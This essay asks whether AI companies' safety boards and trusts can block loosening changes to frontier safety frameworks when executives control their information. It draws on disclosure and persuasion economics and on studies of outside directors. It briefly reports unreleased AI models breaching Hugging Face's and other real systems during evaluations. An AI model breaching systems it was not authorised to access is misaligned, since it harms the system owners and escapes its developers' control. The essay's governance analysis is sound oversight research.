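# Can an independent AI safety body use its veto if management supplies its information?

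## Consent bodies and where their information comes from

A consent body is a board, committee, trust or agency whose approval an organisation needs before a decision takes effect. Boards of directors approve large corporate decisions, for example, and aviation regulators approve new aircraft. Since 2023, a few AI companies have given boards and trusts a say over the rules the companies use to judge whether a model is safe to build or release. Such a body usually learns about a proposal from the executives who made it, so even with an undisputed right to refuse, it may approve a change that it would have turned down with better information. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome, and a body like this can have the first without the second. The question is whether it can still block a harmful policy change, and what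 would help it most: its own staff, a right to inspect records, or contact with the company's safety researchers.

### Safety frameworks and how they change

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025.

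Under most frameworks, if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of threshold, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model counts as "High" when it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have them while the model is still in development. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision.

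Companies have decent reasons to want that, because tests become outdated and a threshold written years ahead can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

Some revisions are loosening changes, meaning amendments or reinterpretations that weaken the framework's requirements. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, but the same rewrite added a duty to publish regular risk reports. Williams and Freund analysed the rewrite for the research group GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and their view of it went from rather negative to more positive. A body reviewing a mixed package like this has to work out which parts loosen the framework, and by how much.

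Staff usually draft a change to a safety policy, executives propose it, and another body approves it or gives its opinion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the leadership reviews changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, gets "visibility" into the process, and the board may reverse the decision.

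California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so amending that document also changes the company's legal obligations. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for this purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to present material updates to the SSC "for oversight" but does not require the committee's approval.

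### Consent, consultation and two kinds of veto

Changes to Anthropic's RSP require the board's approval. The LTBT must be consulted before the decision but cannot block a change, though it does have a veto on a few other matters, such as the choice of outside reviewers for risk reports. Good information matters at least as much to a body that is only consulted as to one with a veto, because it can influence the decision only through its arguments.

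The OpenAI board's power to reverse a decision is weaker than a veto because it relies on the directors to notice the decision. Under a consent rule, executives must ask before making a change, whereas a change subject to reversal goes ahead unless the directors hear of it, object and act.

A veto over policy also differs from a veto over a model release, which the SSC has. OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a release over unresolved safety concerns. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a later memorandum with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a release even when the model would meet the company's own thresholds.

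A release decision concerns one model that has already been tested, while a policy decision sets rules for models that haven't been built yet. A policy can also cover training and internal use, where a release veto may never apply. Changing the policy can weaken a release veto too. Suppose a company raises a threshold in spring, and in autumn a model passes only because of the change. A committee with only a release veto can still refuse, but it no longer has the written rule that would have supported its refusal.

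### What a body needs to know

In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework requires training to stop if a model solves 20 of 40 set hacking tasks, until stronger security is in place. Executives ask the consent body to raise the threshold to 30. They argue in a memo that the tasks have proved easier than real attacks, so a score of 20 no longer signals danger. They believe this, and they may be right. But they leave out that a model now in training solved 18 of the tasks last week and gains about one a week, so under the current rule its training would probably have to stop soon.

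The body needs the exact differences between the old and new text, not a summary. The new wording might, for example, also have testers leave the model's safety refusals on. A model that refuses to hack would then score low whatever its ability, which is why OpenAI has its testers use versions that almost never refuse. That clause could matter more than the move from 20 to 30, and only a line-by-line comparison would reveal it. Anthropic's public log (2026) offers such comparisons for several small revisions of the RSP but lists none for version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026, where a reader would have needed one most.

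The body also needs the reason for the change, in a form it can test. If the stated reason is that the tasks are too easy, someone must have compared them with real attacks, and the body should see that comparison. Management does not always give a reason. Williams and Freund noticed that the February rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks from the RSP without an explanation in the new text, and they could only guess why.

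A consent body also needs to know whether a model in development is about to breach the old rule. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* that it expected to update the document again before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that a coming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and announced that the framework would change. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed the model as Critical under the existing rules. OpenAI presented its new measures as a tightening, and a model close to a threshold often exposes a badly drawn one. But a company that wanted to escape its own rule would change it at the same moment. A body that does not know which models are in training and how they score cannot tell the two situations apart.

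Recent incidents and near misses matter to the decision because they show whether the present safeguards work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic had since found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. Incidents of that size become public, but a near miss that may be just as informative probably does not if staff contained it within an hour.

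Internal dissent can easily fail to reach a consent body. In the example, the engineer who wrote the 40 tasks may think they track real attacks rather well. Anthropic requires internal feedback on each risk report to go to the board and the LTBT with the report, but the clause on changes to the policy itself has no such requirement.

Last, the body needs to know what the change permits in practice. It can find out by applying the old and new texts to existing and expected models and seeing where the results differ. The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's RSP dealt with such a case. The RSP had a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, and people had asked whether a model would cross it if AI was doing a great deal of the work while overall progress stayed level or slowed. Anthropic answered no. That answer is defensible, but it determines whether the rule applies in a quite plausible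 situation, and few directors would have inferred it from the threshold's wording alone.

### Loosening without an amendment

A consent body can veto a change only if somebody submits it. A framework can also weaken because the people who apply it start to interpret it more loosely, and then there is no proposal to veto. Both companies leave interpretation largely to insiders. Under Anthropic's RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

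Somebody has to make such calls, and most of them are surely harmless. For example, Anthropic has said that in 2024 it replaced the test tasks the RSP specified for autonomous capabilities without first amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Anthropic judged the new tasks a stronger test and later clarified the text. Even if they were stronger, Anthropic could have introduced weaker tasks the same way, and the board would have had no amendment to vote on.

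Sorting changes by importance has a similar effect. Only "material" updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go to the SSC, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the update process. In the invented example, an executive could present the raised figure as a material change and classify the sentence about refusals as a clarification to test procedure.

### Where the information can come from

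Consent bodies most often get their information from management briefings, which include memos, slides and executives' answers to questions. Anthropic commits to brief the LTBT regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. Briefings take few resources and are often good, and the people who give them know the subject best. They are also the clearest example of management-supplied information, meaning information that reaches the body only because executives chose, prepared or permitted it.

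A body can have its own staff, whom management cannot hire, pay or dismiss. They are useful partly because they have the time to read the test logs and the skill to recognize a suspicious one. Neither the governance section of the RSP nor the decision-making appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* provides for such staff, though a body may get them under some other agreement.

Audit access is the right of the body or its agents to inspect records, systems and raw test results without management choosing what they see. This goes further than a right to ask for information. For example, the SSC can require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership, but the leadership writes those reports.

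Direct channels let employees reach the body without going through their managers. A hotline that goes to an executive is not a direct channel. Under the RSP, staff can report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive outside that officer's reporting line, and the board normally learns of these reports from company updates. The policy does not guarantee that a director will be among the recipients unless the report concerns the officer's own conduct.

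The rest are outside parties: auditors, contracted testers, regulators, journalists and other laboratories. Their independence depends on what they can see. Anthropic provides for external reviewers who receive a nearly unredacted risk report and may publish their disagreements with it, and the company expects to spend some time on their questions. But they are still reviewing a document that Anthropic's staff wrote. Williams and Freund conclude that the new transparency measures "still largely rely on self-reporting".

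### Five ways the information can fail

A body can be poorly informed in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Management can withhold information, as in the example, where the executives know about the score of 18 and do not pass it on. OpenAI's board made a related complaint in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

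Selective information is harder to catch because every item in it is true. The company may have compared its 40 tasks with real attacks in ten different ways, and the memo may describe only the three comparisons in which the tasks looked easiest. A director who checks each figure against the records will find no error. To spot the problem, the director would have to see the other seven comparisons or know to ask how many comparisons the company made.

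Giving the body false information, such as a statement that no current model is near the threshold, is riskier for management than selecting what to report, because anyone who checks the test logs could discover the falsehood. Even occasional audit access might therefore deter false statements. It would do less to deter selective reporting, which management can always defend as a summary.

Accurate and complete information can still come too late. The score of 18 might reach the body the day after the vote, or the evening before, on page 140 of an appendix. Sometimes the procedure itself puts management's decision first. For an ordinary risk report at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that follow from it, then share their decision with the board and the LTBT. Both bodies' approval is required only when the case for going ahead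 relies heavily on comparison with the risks other developers already impose.

Finally, management may not have the information itself. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Even an honest briefing before that date would have left out whatever happened in the unmonitored runs. Audit access does not help where there is no record to inspect. A direct channel helps if an engineer saw something odd and never told a manager. If nobody saw anything, what happened will stay unknown until someone runs the missing test. A consent body can get that test run only if it knows enough to ask for it and has the power to insist on it.

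## How control of the evidence can defeat a veto

### The better-informed side decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) measures how much control a right to decide gives its holder. In its model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a company's management, face several possible projects and at first don't know which are good. The board investigates and learns the facts with probability E, and management learns them with probability e. If the board knows the facts, it picks the project it likes best. If only management knows them, management recommends its own favourite and the board agrees, since choosing without the facts would probably be worse. So management in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e, even though the board could overrule it every time.

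Suppose directors who meet a few times a year learn the facts about 20% of proposals, while executives know the facts about 90%. Management then controls the 72% of decisions (0.8 × 0.9) where only it knows the facts, and the board controls 20%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to recommend anything. These figures overstate the power of a consent body, which can only approve or reject proposals, because the board in Aghion and Tirole's model can also substitute a project of its own.

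How hard the board investigates depends partly on how far it trusts management. Let B be the value to the board of its favourite project, and α the share of that value it gets on average from management's favourite. Learning the facts is then worth (1 − αe)B to the board. With e at 0.9, this is 73% of B if α is 0.3 but only 19% if α is 0.9. A board that trusts its managers therefore has less reason to check them, and it would presumably be slow to notice if they stopped deserving that trust. Urgency also reduces checking, because the board stops investigating and approves sooner when a decision loses its value faster.

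Management can also affect E, for example by giving the board a good index to the test logs. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate gains from helping a superior investigate only if the share of his own benefit that he would keep under the superior's preferred project is larger than e. If e is 0.9, he would have to keep more than 90% of that benefit. A manager whose aims differ much from the board's therefore does better to let the directors search the records without help.

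Aghion and Tirole's board approves blindly because it expects the recommended project to do no harm on average. A change that loosens a safety framework may well be harmful, so a sensible body that knew nothing about it would refuse. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case in a footnote. If one of the projects would do damage, and management has evidence that the board can check, an uninformed board can withhold approval until management proves that its project is not the damaging one. A safety body might therefore be able to use its veto to get the information it lacks.

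### Treating silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a strong version of this idea in 1981, and Milgrom developed it further with John Roberts in 1986. Suppose a proposed change has a danger rating from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe), all equally likely, and management knows the rating and can prove it. If management stays silent, the body might at first assume the average, 3. But then management would do better to reveal a 1 or a 2. Silence would now imply a 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so management would also reveal a 3 and, by the same reasoning, a 4. Management would then stay silent only about a 5, so the body can infer a 5 from silence.

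Economists call this unravelling. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, wrote that most theories of disclosure at the time predicted that managers would disclose everything if they could make credible announcements. If those theories held for consent bodies, such a body would need no staff or auditors, because it would only have to refuse whatever management had not proved.

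The argument fails when the body cannot tell whether management has anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business, and later economists built on the case in which outsiders do not know how much evidence managers hold. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, explains that managers with bad enough news can withhold it because investors, though sceptical, give them some benefit of the doubt.

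In an invented example, a consent body reviews 100 proposed changes, of which 80 are safe and 20 are harmful, and approves any change it thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe. Management has conclusive test results for half of the safe changes and half of the harmful ones, but shows the body only the 40 good results. The other 60 proposals include 40 safe and 10 harmful changes that nobody tested, and 10 harmful changes whose results management is hiding. Because two thirds of these 60 are safe, the body approves them all, including all 20 harmful changes.

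If the body believed that management had test results for more than three quarters of its proposals, it would do better to refuse any that came without results, but this would also block safe changes that nobody had tested. A complete list of the tests management had run, even without the results, would be a better remedy and would require only fairly narrow audit access. The body could then refuse the 10 proposals that had been tested but came without a result and still approve the untested ones, which would halve the number of harmful approvals.

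### Designing the test

Management usually decides which tests to run as well as which results to show. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much a persuader can gain just by choosing the test. In its model, the persuader cannot lie or hide a result, and the person being persuaded knows exactly how the test works and why the persuader chose it. The paper's example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty, but the same numbers apply directly to a consent body.

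Suppose 30% of proposed changes are safe, and the safety body approves a change when it thinks the change is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without evidence, it would refuse everything, and with a perfect test it would approve only the 30 safe changes in every 100. To get more approvals, management designs a test that all safe changes pass and that harmful changes pass with probability 3/7. Out of 100 proposals, 30 safe and 30 harmful ones pass, and 40 harmful ones fail. A change that passes is therefore exactly 50% likely to be safe. The body approves all 60 if, as Kamenica and Gentzkow assume, it approves when the odds are even.

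If harmful changes passed the test more than 3/7 of the time, the body would stop approving the changes that pass. Let p be the share of changes that are safe, t the lowest probability of safety at which the body approves, and x the chance that a harmful change passes. A change that passes is then safe with probability p / (p + (1 − p)x). Setting this equal to t gives x = p(1 − t) / ((1 − p)t), which is 3/7 here, and the body approves p/t of all proposals, or 60%. Management can achieve this by choosing the test, without knowing which changes are harmful.

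Half of what the body approves is harmful. Its threshold for approval is a 50% chance of safety, so it must consider a harmful approval exactly as bad as a safe one is good, and its 30 good decisions and 30 bad ones cancel out. Although management has followed every disclosure rule and the body has reasoned correctly, the body has done no better with its veto than if it had refused everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational decision-maker would gain the persuader more, so a body that understands the test will approve at most 60%. A body that treated a pass as proof of safety might approve more.

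A stricter body protects the public better. If it requires 90% confidence that a change is safe, management has to design a test that only one in 21 harmful changes passes. The body then approves 33% of proposals, and the number of harmful changes approved falls from 30 to about 3 in every 100 proposals. But the body gains nothing by its own standards. If it requires 90% confidence, it must consider approving a harmful change nine times as bad as approving a safe one is good, so the harm from the 3.3 harmful approvals exactly cancels the good from the 30 safe ones. Management still captures the whole benefit of the testing.

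In principle, a body could protect its veto by committing in advance to how it will use it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if the body could bind itself to refuse unless it was certain, management would have to reveal everything. Certainty is too much to ask in AI safety, but the body could instead announce a minimum standard for the test and refuse any proposal that came with a weaker one. It would be tempted to approve such a proposal once it arrived, but the temptation should be small, because management has left it almost indifferent between approving and refusing.

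Management may also run further tests in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find that this ability need not leave the prosecutor worse off. A favorable result already secures the conviction and an unfavorable one already proves innocence, so the prosecutor gains nothing from a secret follow-up test and the judge has no reason to suspect one. This changes if the decision-maker has a middle option, such as approval with conditions, because a management that expected conditional approval could test again and reveal only good news. If the body is unsure enough how many extra tests management can run, its suspicion leaves management worse off than an enforceable promise not to test further would. If the body knows the number, management can dispel the suspicion by showing that many results.

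Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove the public test and find that the persuader can often still do as well as before. In their example, half of all products are good, and a customer buys if at least 75% confident that the product is good. All good products pass the seller's test, and so do 20% of bad ones. The seller can always run one test, and after each test has an even chance of being able to run another. The seller repeats the test as often as possible and shows the customer a single pass if there is one. With repetition, a third of bad products get a pass, so a customer who accounts for the repetition is exactly 75% confident after seeing one. A customer who believed the seller had run only one test would be 83% confident.

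In practice, management writes the proposal and designs the evidence. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, place policies on a line, with the current policy at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1. The veto player does not know its own ideal point, and accepts a proposal that is at least as close to its best estimate of that point as the current policy is. Suppose the point is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Without evidence, the veto player's best estimate is 0, so it rejects any change. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the distance from their ideals, the proposer's best test reveals only whether the point lies above −1/3. When it does, which happens two times in three, the estimate rises to 1/3 and the veto player accepts a policy of 2/3, two thirds of the way to the proposer's ideal. Kim and colleagues find that persuasion helps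 a proposer most when the two sides' interests are far apart, which is also when a veto seems most necessary.

### Adding an independent audit

An obvious remedy is to give the body its own evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that even a little extra information after a "guilty" test result would make the judge better off. This holds if the prosecutor keeps the same test. Their paper also allows for a persuader who expects the extra information, but it gives no numbers for that case. The calculation below is therefore new, though it builds on their example, and is not a published result.

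This example keeps the 30 safe and 70 harmful changes and the 50% standard. An independent auditor examines every change that passes management's test. The auditor catches each harmful one with the same probability d, whatever the weaknesses of management's test, and never objects to a safe one. Management knows d when it designs the test, and if the auditor catches a harmful change, management loses only that proposal.

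If harmful changes pass management's test with probability x, then 70 × x × (1 − d) of them pass both checks, alongside the 30 safe ones. The body approves these changes as long as no more than 30 are harmful. Management therefore raises x until exactly 30 harmful changes pass both checks, which gives x = 3 / (7(1 − d)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when d is 4/7, or about 57%. At higher values of d, every change passes management's test, and the number of harmful changes approved is 70(1 − d), which falls as d rises.

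| Chance that the audit catches a harmful change (d) | Harmful changes that pass management's redesigned test, of 70 | Harmful approvals per 100 proposals, old test | Harmful approvals per 100 proposals, redesigned test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| 4/7 | 70 | 13 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 3 | 7 |

Management can cancel the benefit of an audit that catches half of all harmful changes by making the test easier. With the old test, which 30 harmful changes pass, the audit would halve the harmful approvals. With an easier test that 60 pass, the auditor catches 30 and the body approves the other 30, as many as before the audit. If the audit catches 80% of harmful changes (d = 0.8), it does help. The body approves 44 changes, 14 of them harmful, and finally does better than it would by refusing everything.

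A stricter body needs an even better auditor. At a 90% standard, harmful approvals stay at about 3 per 100 proposals until the audit catches more than 20 of every 21 harmful changes (about 95%). The strict standard had already forced management to use a demanding test, so management has a lot of room to relax that test and offset the benefit of the audit.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that management can redesign its test without difficulty. Real test suites take months to build, and the staff who build them may object to making them easier. If an auditor catches an executive promoting a harmful change, the executive may also face a penalty beyond losing the proposal. That risk would give management a reason not to submit harmful changes, so even a weak audit could deter some of them. But an auditor who relied on management's records would probably miss what management's test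 missed, and would achieve less than the table suggests.

Published models also show that extra information can leave a decision-maker worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosing evidence is burdensome, because the people who hold the evidence disclose less of it when the decision-maker has better outside information. If concealing evidence is burdensome instead, informants tend to encourage one another to reveal more. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) cites two other studies, by Bizzotto and colleagues and by Matysková and Montes, in which a decision-maker's own research can hurt both sides.

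A modest audit would therefore be worth much more if the body also controlled the test. If the body could require management to keep the old test, an auditor who caught half of all harmful changes would cut harmful approvals from 30 to 15. Someone would have to notice when a new test was easier than the old one, and technical staff are better suited to that than part-time directors.

### What management tells a body that can only refuse

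In the models so far, the body could check what management showed it. But much of what a board hears is judgement it cannot check, such as an executive's view of how well a set of hacking tasks matches real attacks. Whether executives share such judgement candidly depends on what they expect the board to do with it.

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira published a model of this problem in 2007. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also gives the directors what they need to monitor him. He therefore tells the board more when he wants its advice and less when he fears its interference. *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) summarises an early draft of Adams and Ferreira's paper, in which a board may want to promise not to use what managers tell it when evaluating their performance.

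In the model Harris and Raviv published in 2008, insiders know things that outside directors don't, and they want the company to be larger than is best for its owners. If outsiders control the board, insiders hold back information, and the outsiders decide on poorer evidence. The owners can therefore sometimes do better when insiders control the board. This is relevant to the US board rules of 2002 and 2003, which required more independent directors.

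The loss can be large. Suppose the right threshold for a safety test lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and the chief executive knows the right value but always wants the threshold set 10 points higher. In the standard economic model of unverifiable advice, the executive can credibly tell the board only whether the right value is above or below 30. The board then sets the threshold at 65 or 15, the middle of the range in each case. The cutoff is 30 because an executive who knows the right value is exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, and so has no reason to mislead the board. If the executive wanted the threshold more than 25 points above the right value, the board could not believe any of the executive's advice.

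Directors can also try to learn for themselves what the executive knows. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) shows that if directors succeed, they can recognise a biased choice and veto it, so the executive cannot follow his own bias even where the board has delegated the decision to him. But the paper also points out that an executive can protect himself by choosing complex projects that outsiders find hard to understand. A long rewrite of a safety framework could have the same effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

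None of these boards is quite like a body that can only refuse, so this paragraph is an inference from the models. Such a body gives management no advice, which removes one reason to tell it anything. Management may fear it less than a board that can dismiss executives, but anything management volunteers can still only make a refusal more likely. The one remaining reason to share information is the need for approval. If the body refuses by default, management will probably supply little more than the evidence it needs to win the vote, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. If the body approves by default, management doesn't need to supply any. To learn more, the body would need informants who are not seeking its approval, such as its own staff or safety researchers who can reach it directly.

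The power to amend proposals might help. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician can choose any policy on a scale, so no single level of evidence turns a refusal into an approval. The lobbyist does best to reveal everything if their interests are close enough, and nothing if they are too far apart. Similarly, a management that broadly shared a consent body's aims might give it fuller evidence if the body could set a threshold at 24, say, instead of only accepting or refusing management's 30.

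Some experimental evidence suggests that a bare veto can work. Harris and Raviv describe a 2003 study by Gillette and colleagues in which uninformed outsiders could veto projects that better-informed insiders wanted. The average project was bad. In the great majority of the experiments only good projects went through, although in theory the outsiders might have vetoed everything. Harris and Raviv suspect that if the average project had been good, the outsiders would mostly have approved everything, including bad projects. A consent body that generally trusts its company and sees most policy changes as sensible updates is closer to the case where the average project is good.

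## Outside directors after the US board rules of 2002 and 2003

An outside director is a board member who is not an employee and has no material business tie to the company. Harris and Raviv's model implies that a company can do worse when poorly informed outside directors control its board. Comparing companies is a poor way to test this, because companies choose their own boards. For example, a company that is losing money may appoint outsiders to reassure its investors, and the outsiders would then seem to have caused the losses.

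In 2002 and 2003, new US rules took this choice away from some companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required a listed company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its accounts, to consist entirely of outsiders. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required most listed companies to have an outside majority on the whole board. Lawmakers were responding to scandals such as the collapse of Enron, although Tung (2011) points out in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* that 11 of Enron's 14 directors were independent at the time. Many companies already met the new rules, so researchers could compare them with those that had to change their boards whether or not it suited them.

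### When outsiders help and when they hurt

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the rules to test whether the effect of outside directors depends on how hard a company is to understand. They measured this with stock analysts' forecasts of each company's earnings. They counted a company as hard to understand if few analysts followed it, if the analysts' forecasts differed widely, or if the average forecast missed the actual earnings by a lot. They combined the three measures into one score for each company's information cost.

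An early version of the paper, *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2007), describes the method in detail. It covers about a thousand companies, 36% of which did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000. By 2005, those companies had raised the outsiders' share of board seats by about 11 percentage points more than the others had. In simplified form, the researchers then estimated

ΔV = βΔI + γ(ΔI × C) + other factors,

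where ΔV is the change in a company's performance from 2000 to 2005, C is its information cost, and ΔI is the change in the outsiders' share of seats, as predicted from whether the company met the rule in 2000. The effect of adding outsiders is therefore β + γC. If β is positive and γ is negative, outsiders help where information is cheap and do harm once C is high enough.

Across all companies, adding outsiders had no significant effect on performance, which agrees with earlier research. However, this average combined two opposite effects. The table shows the published estimates, as Tung reports them, for a ten-percentage-point increase in the outsiders' share, or about one seat on a board of ten. Tobin's Q is the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them.

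| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the lowest information cost | Quarter with the highest information cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Tobin's Q | +8.1% | −15.8% |
| Annual stock return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. In the 2007 version, the effects on return on assets and Tobin's Q were about twice as large as in the published study. When Duchin and colleagues left out the correction for companies' own choices, the gain in return on assets at easily understood companies shrank by more than four fifths. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that not yet meeting the rule in 2000 affected later performance only through the board. This is plausible, but the period also includes the end of the dot-com boom, which hit some kinds of company much harder than others. The published study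 checked that differences in industry and company size could not explain the pattern.

The study found that directors' financial expertise, academic posts and executive jobs elsewhere had no significant effect on performance. This gives little support to the idea that a consent body could make up for poor information by appointing experts. However, the finding may not apply to technical experts on a safety body, because knowing about finance is very different from being able to read the log of a hacking test.

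Tung raises two objections to the measure of information cost. Companies can influence it by choosing how much guidance to give analysts about future earnings. Directors also see far more than analysts do, so a company that analysts find hard to understand may be clear to its board. The second objection gives some reason for optimism about consent bodies. If information cost depends on directors' access, a body with its own staff or audit access could move from the harmful column of the table towards the helpful one. But Duchin and colleagues did not measure directors' access, so their results cannot show which kind of access would help most.

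### Information that adapts to the board

A new outside majority might also demand better information and get it. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2012), in *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?*, used the stock exchange rules to test this in a sample of 1,892 companies. About 30% of them lacked an outside majority at first. Those companies raised the average share of outsiders on their boards by 43%, mostly by replacing insiders.

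Information about companies generally improved after the new board rules. One measure was the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. The part of that gap that protects dealers against better-informed traders shrank. Managers also published earnings forecasts more often and made them more precise.

The exception was companies whose managers were hard to remove, where forecasts became rarer and vaguer after outsiders joined the board. Adams and Ferreira's model would predict this of a chief executive who fears interference. Armstrong and colleagues judged how hard managers were to remove by the share of the company that insiders owned and by how many of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. The evidence is limited, since the other measures of transparency showed no such difference. But it suggests that a consent body is more likely to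 get good information by asking for it if managers have something to lose by refusing.

It is less clear whether better disclosure also leads companies to appoint more outsiders. After a new accounting standard forced some US companies to reveal more about their operations, analysts' forecasts became more precise and the companies appointed more independent directors. However, these findings did not hold up in other data.

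The findings above concern what investors could see. Directors' own contact with managers, by contrast, may have fallen. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015), in *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity*, counted board and committee meetings at US companies from 1996 to 2010, weighting each meeting by the number of directors on the board or committee. At large and medium-sized companies, committees' share of this activity rose from 36% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 52% after it. The share of committee work done with no insider present rose from 21% to 41%.

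Companies with more active boards tended to have lower value, mainly where committees did much of the work and outside directors had little contact with insiders. The results are preliminary, and cause and effect are hard to separate because boards meet more often when a company is in trouble. Adams and colleagues tried to address this by using the same directors' activity at other companies. If they are right, a safety body that meets without insiders can speak more freely but may lose its best chance to question the people who know the most. It would then need another source of information, such as staff who work inside the company.

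### What directors' share trades suggest they know

Ordinary outside directors may know more than the theory assumes. Ravina and Sapienza, in *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010), used directors' share trades to assess how much they know. US law requires executives and directors to report trades in their own company's shares. A director who knows little about the company should do no better than the market on these trades, and one who knows as much as the executives should do about as well as the executives. The study covered about 528,000 trades at more than 10,000 companies between 1986 and 2003.

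Shares that executives bought beat the market by an average of 12.1% over the next 180 trading days, compared with about 10% for shares bought by independent directors of the same companies. Directors on the audit committee did nearly two percentage points better than other independent directors, and those who missed more than a quarter of meetings generally did worse, though not at every horizon. Ravina and Sapienza considered whether executives were giving directors profitable tips in return for gentler supervision. If so, members of the committees that set pay and nominate directors should have gained the most. The results fit better with directors learning about the company by doing their work.

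The gap between executives' and outside directors' returns was widest at companies with the weakest shareholder rights, where executives' purchases beat the market by 21%, and disappeared at companies with the strongest. Outside directors therefore seem to have known least, relative to management, where shareholders had the fewest other protections.

Because directors might hear plenty of good news and little bad news, Ravina and Sapienza also looked at sales in the 120 trading days before a large fall in the share price. Independent directors who sold when no executive did beat the market by 3.3% over 180 trading days, so they were not simply copying executives. In a much smaller sample of sales around corrections to published accounts, they did about as well as executives. These tests are weaker than they look because they select sales made close to bad news, and someone who sold at random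 in those months would also have avoided some of the fall.

Even the evidence on purchases has limits. Only about half of the independent directors at an average company traded in a given year. Executives may also hold back from their most profitable trades for fear of prosecution, which would make the gap in knowledge between them and the directors look smaller than it is. In addition, a director can trade profitably with only a general sense of how the business is doing. In the earlier example of the 40 hacking tasks, a director might learn enough in board meetings to buy shares before a successful launch without hearing that the new model had solved 18 of the tasks.

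### What boards do in their meetings

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses the full minutes of 402 board and committee meetings, covering a year at each of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or in part, in 2.5% of their decisions. On 99% of issues they had only one option before them. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues and took some initiative of their own on about as many.

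The longer working paper, *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), shows that outright rejection was even rarer, at 0.9% of decisions. On business matters, boards rejected all or part of a proposal 1% of the time. Some of the largest choices never came to a vote. When one company needed a new strategic partner, its chief executive chose one and told the board afterwards. The directors only had to approve the legal paperwork, two meetings later.

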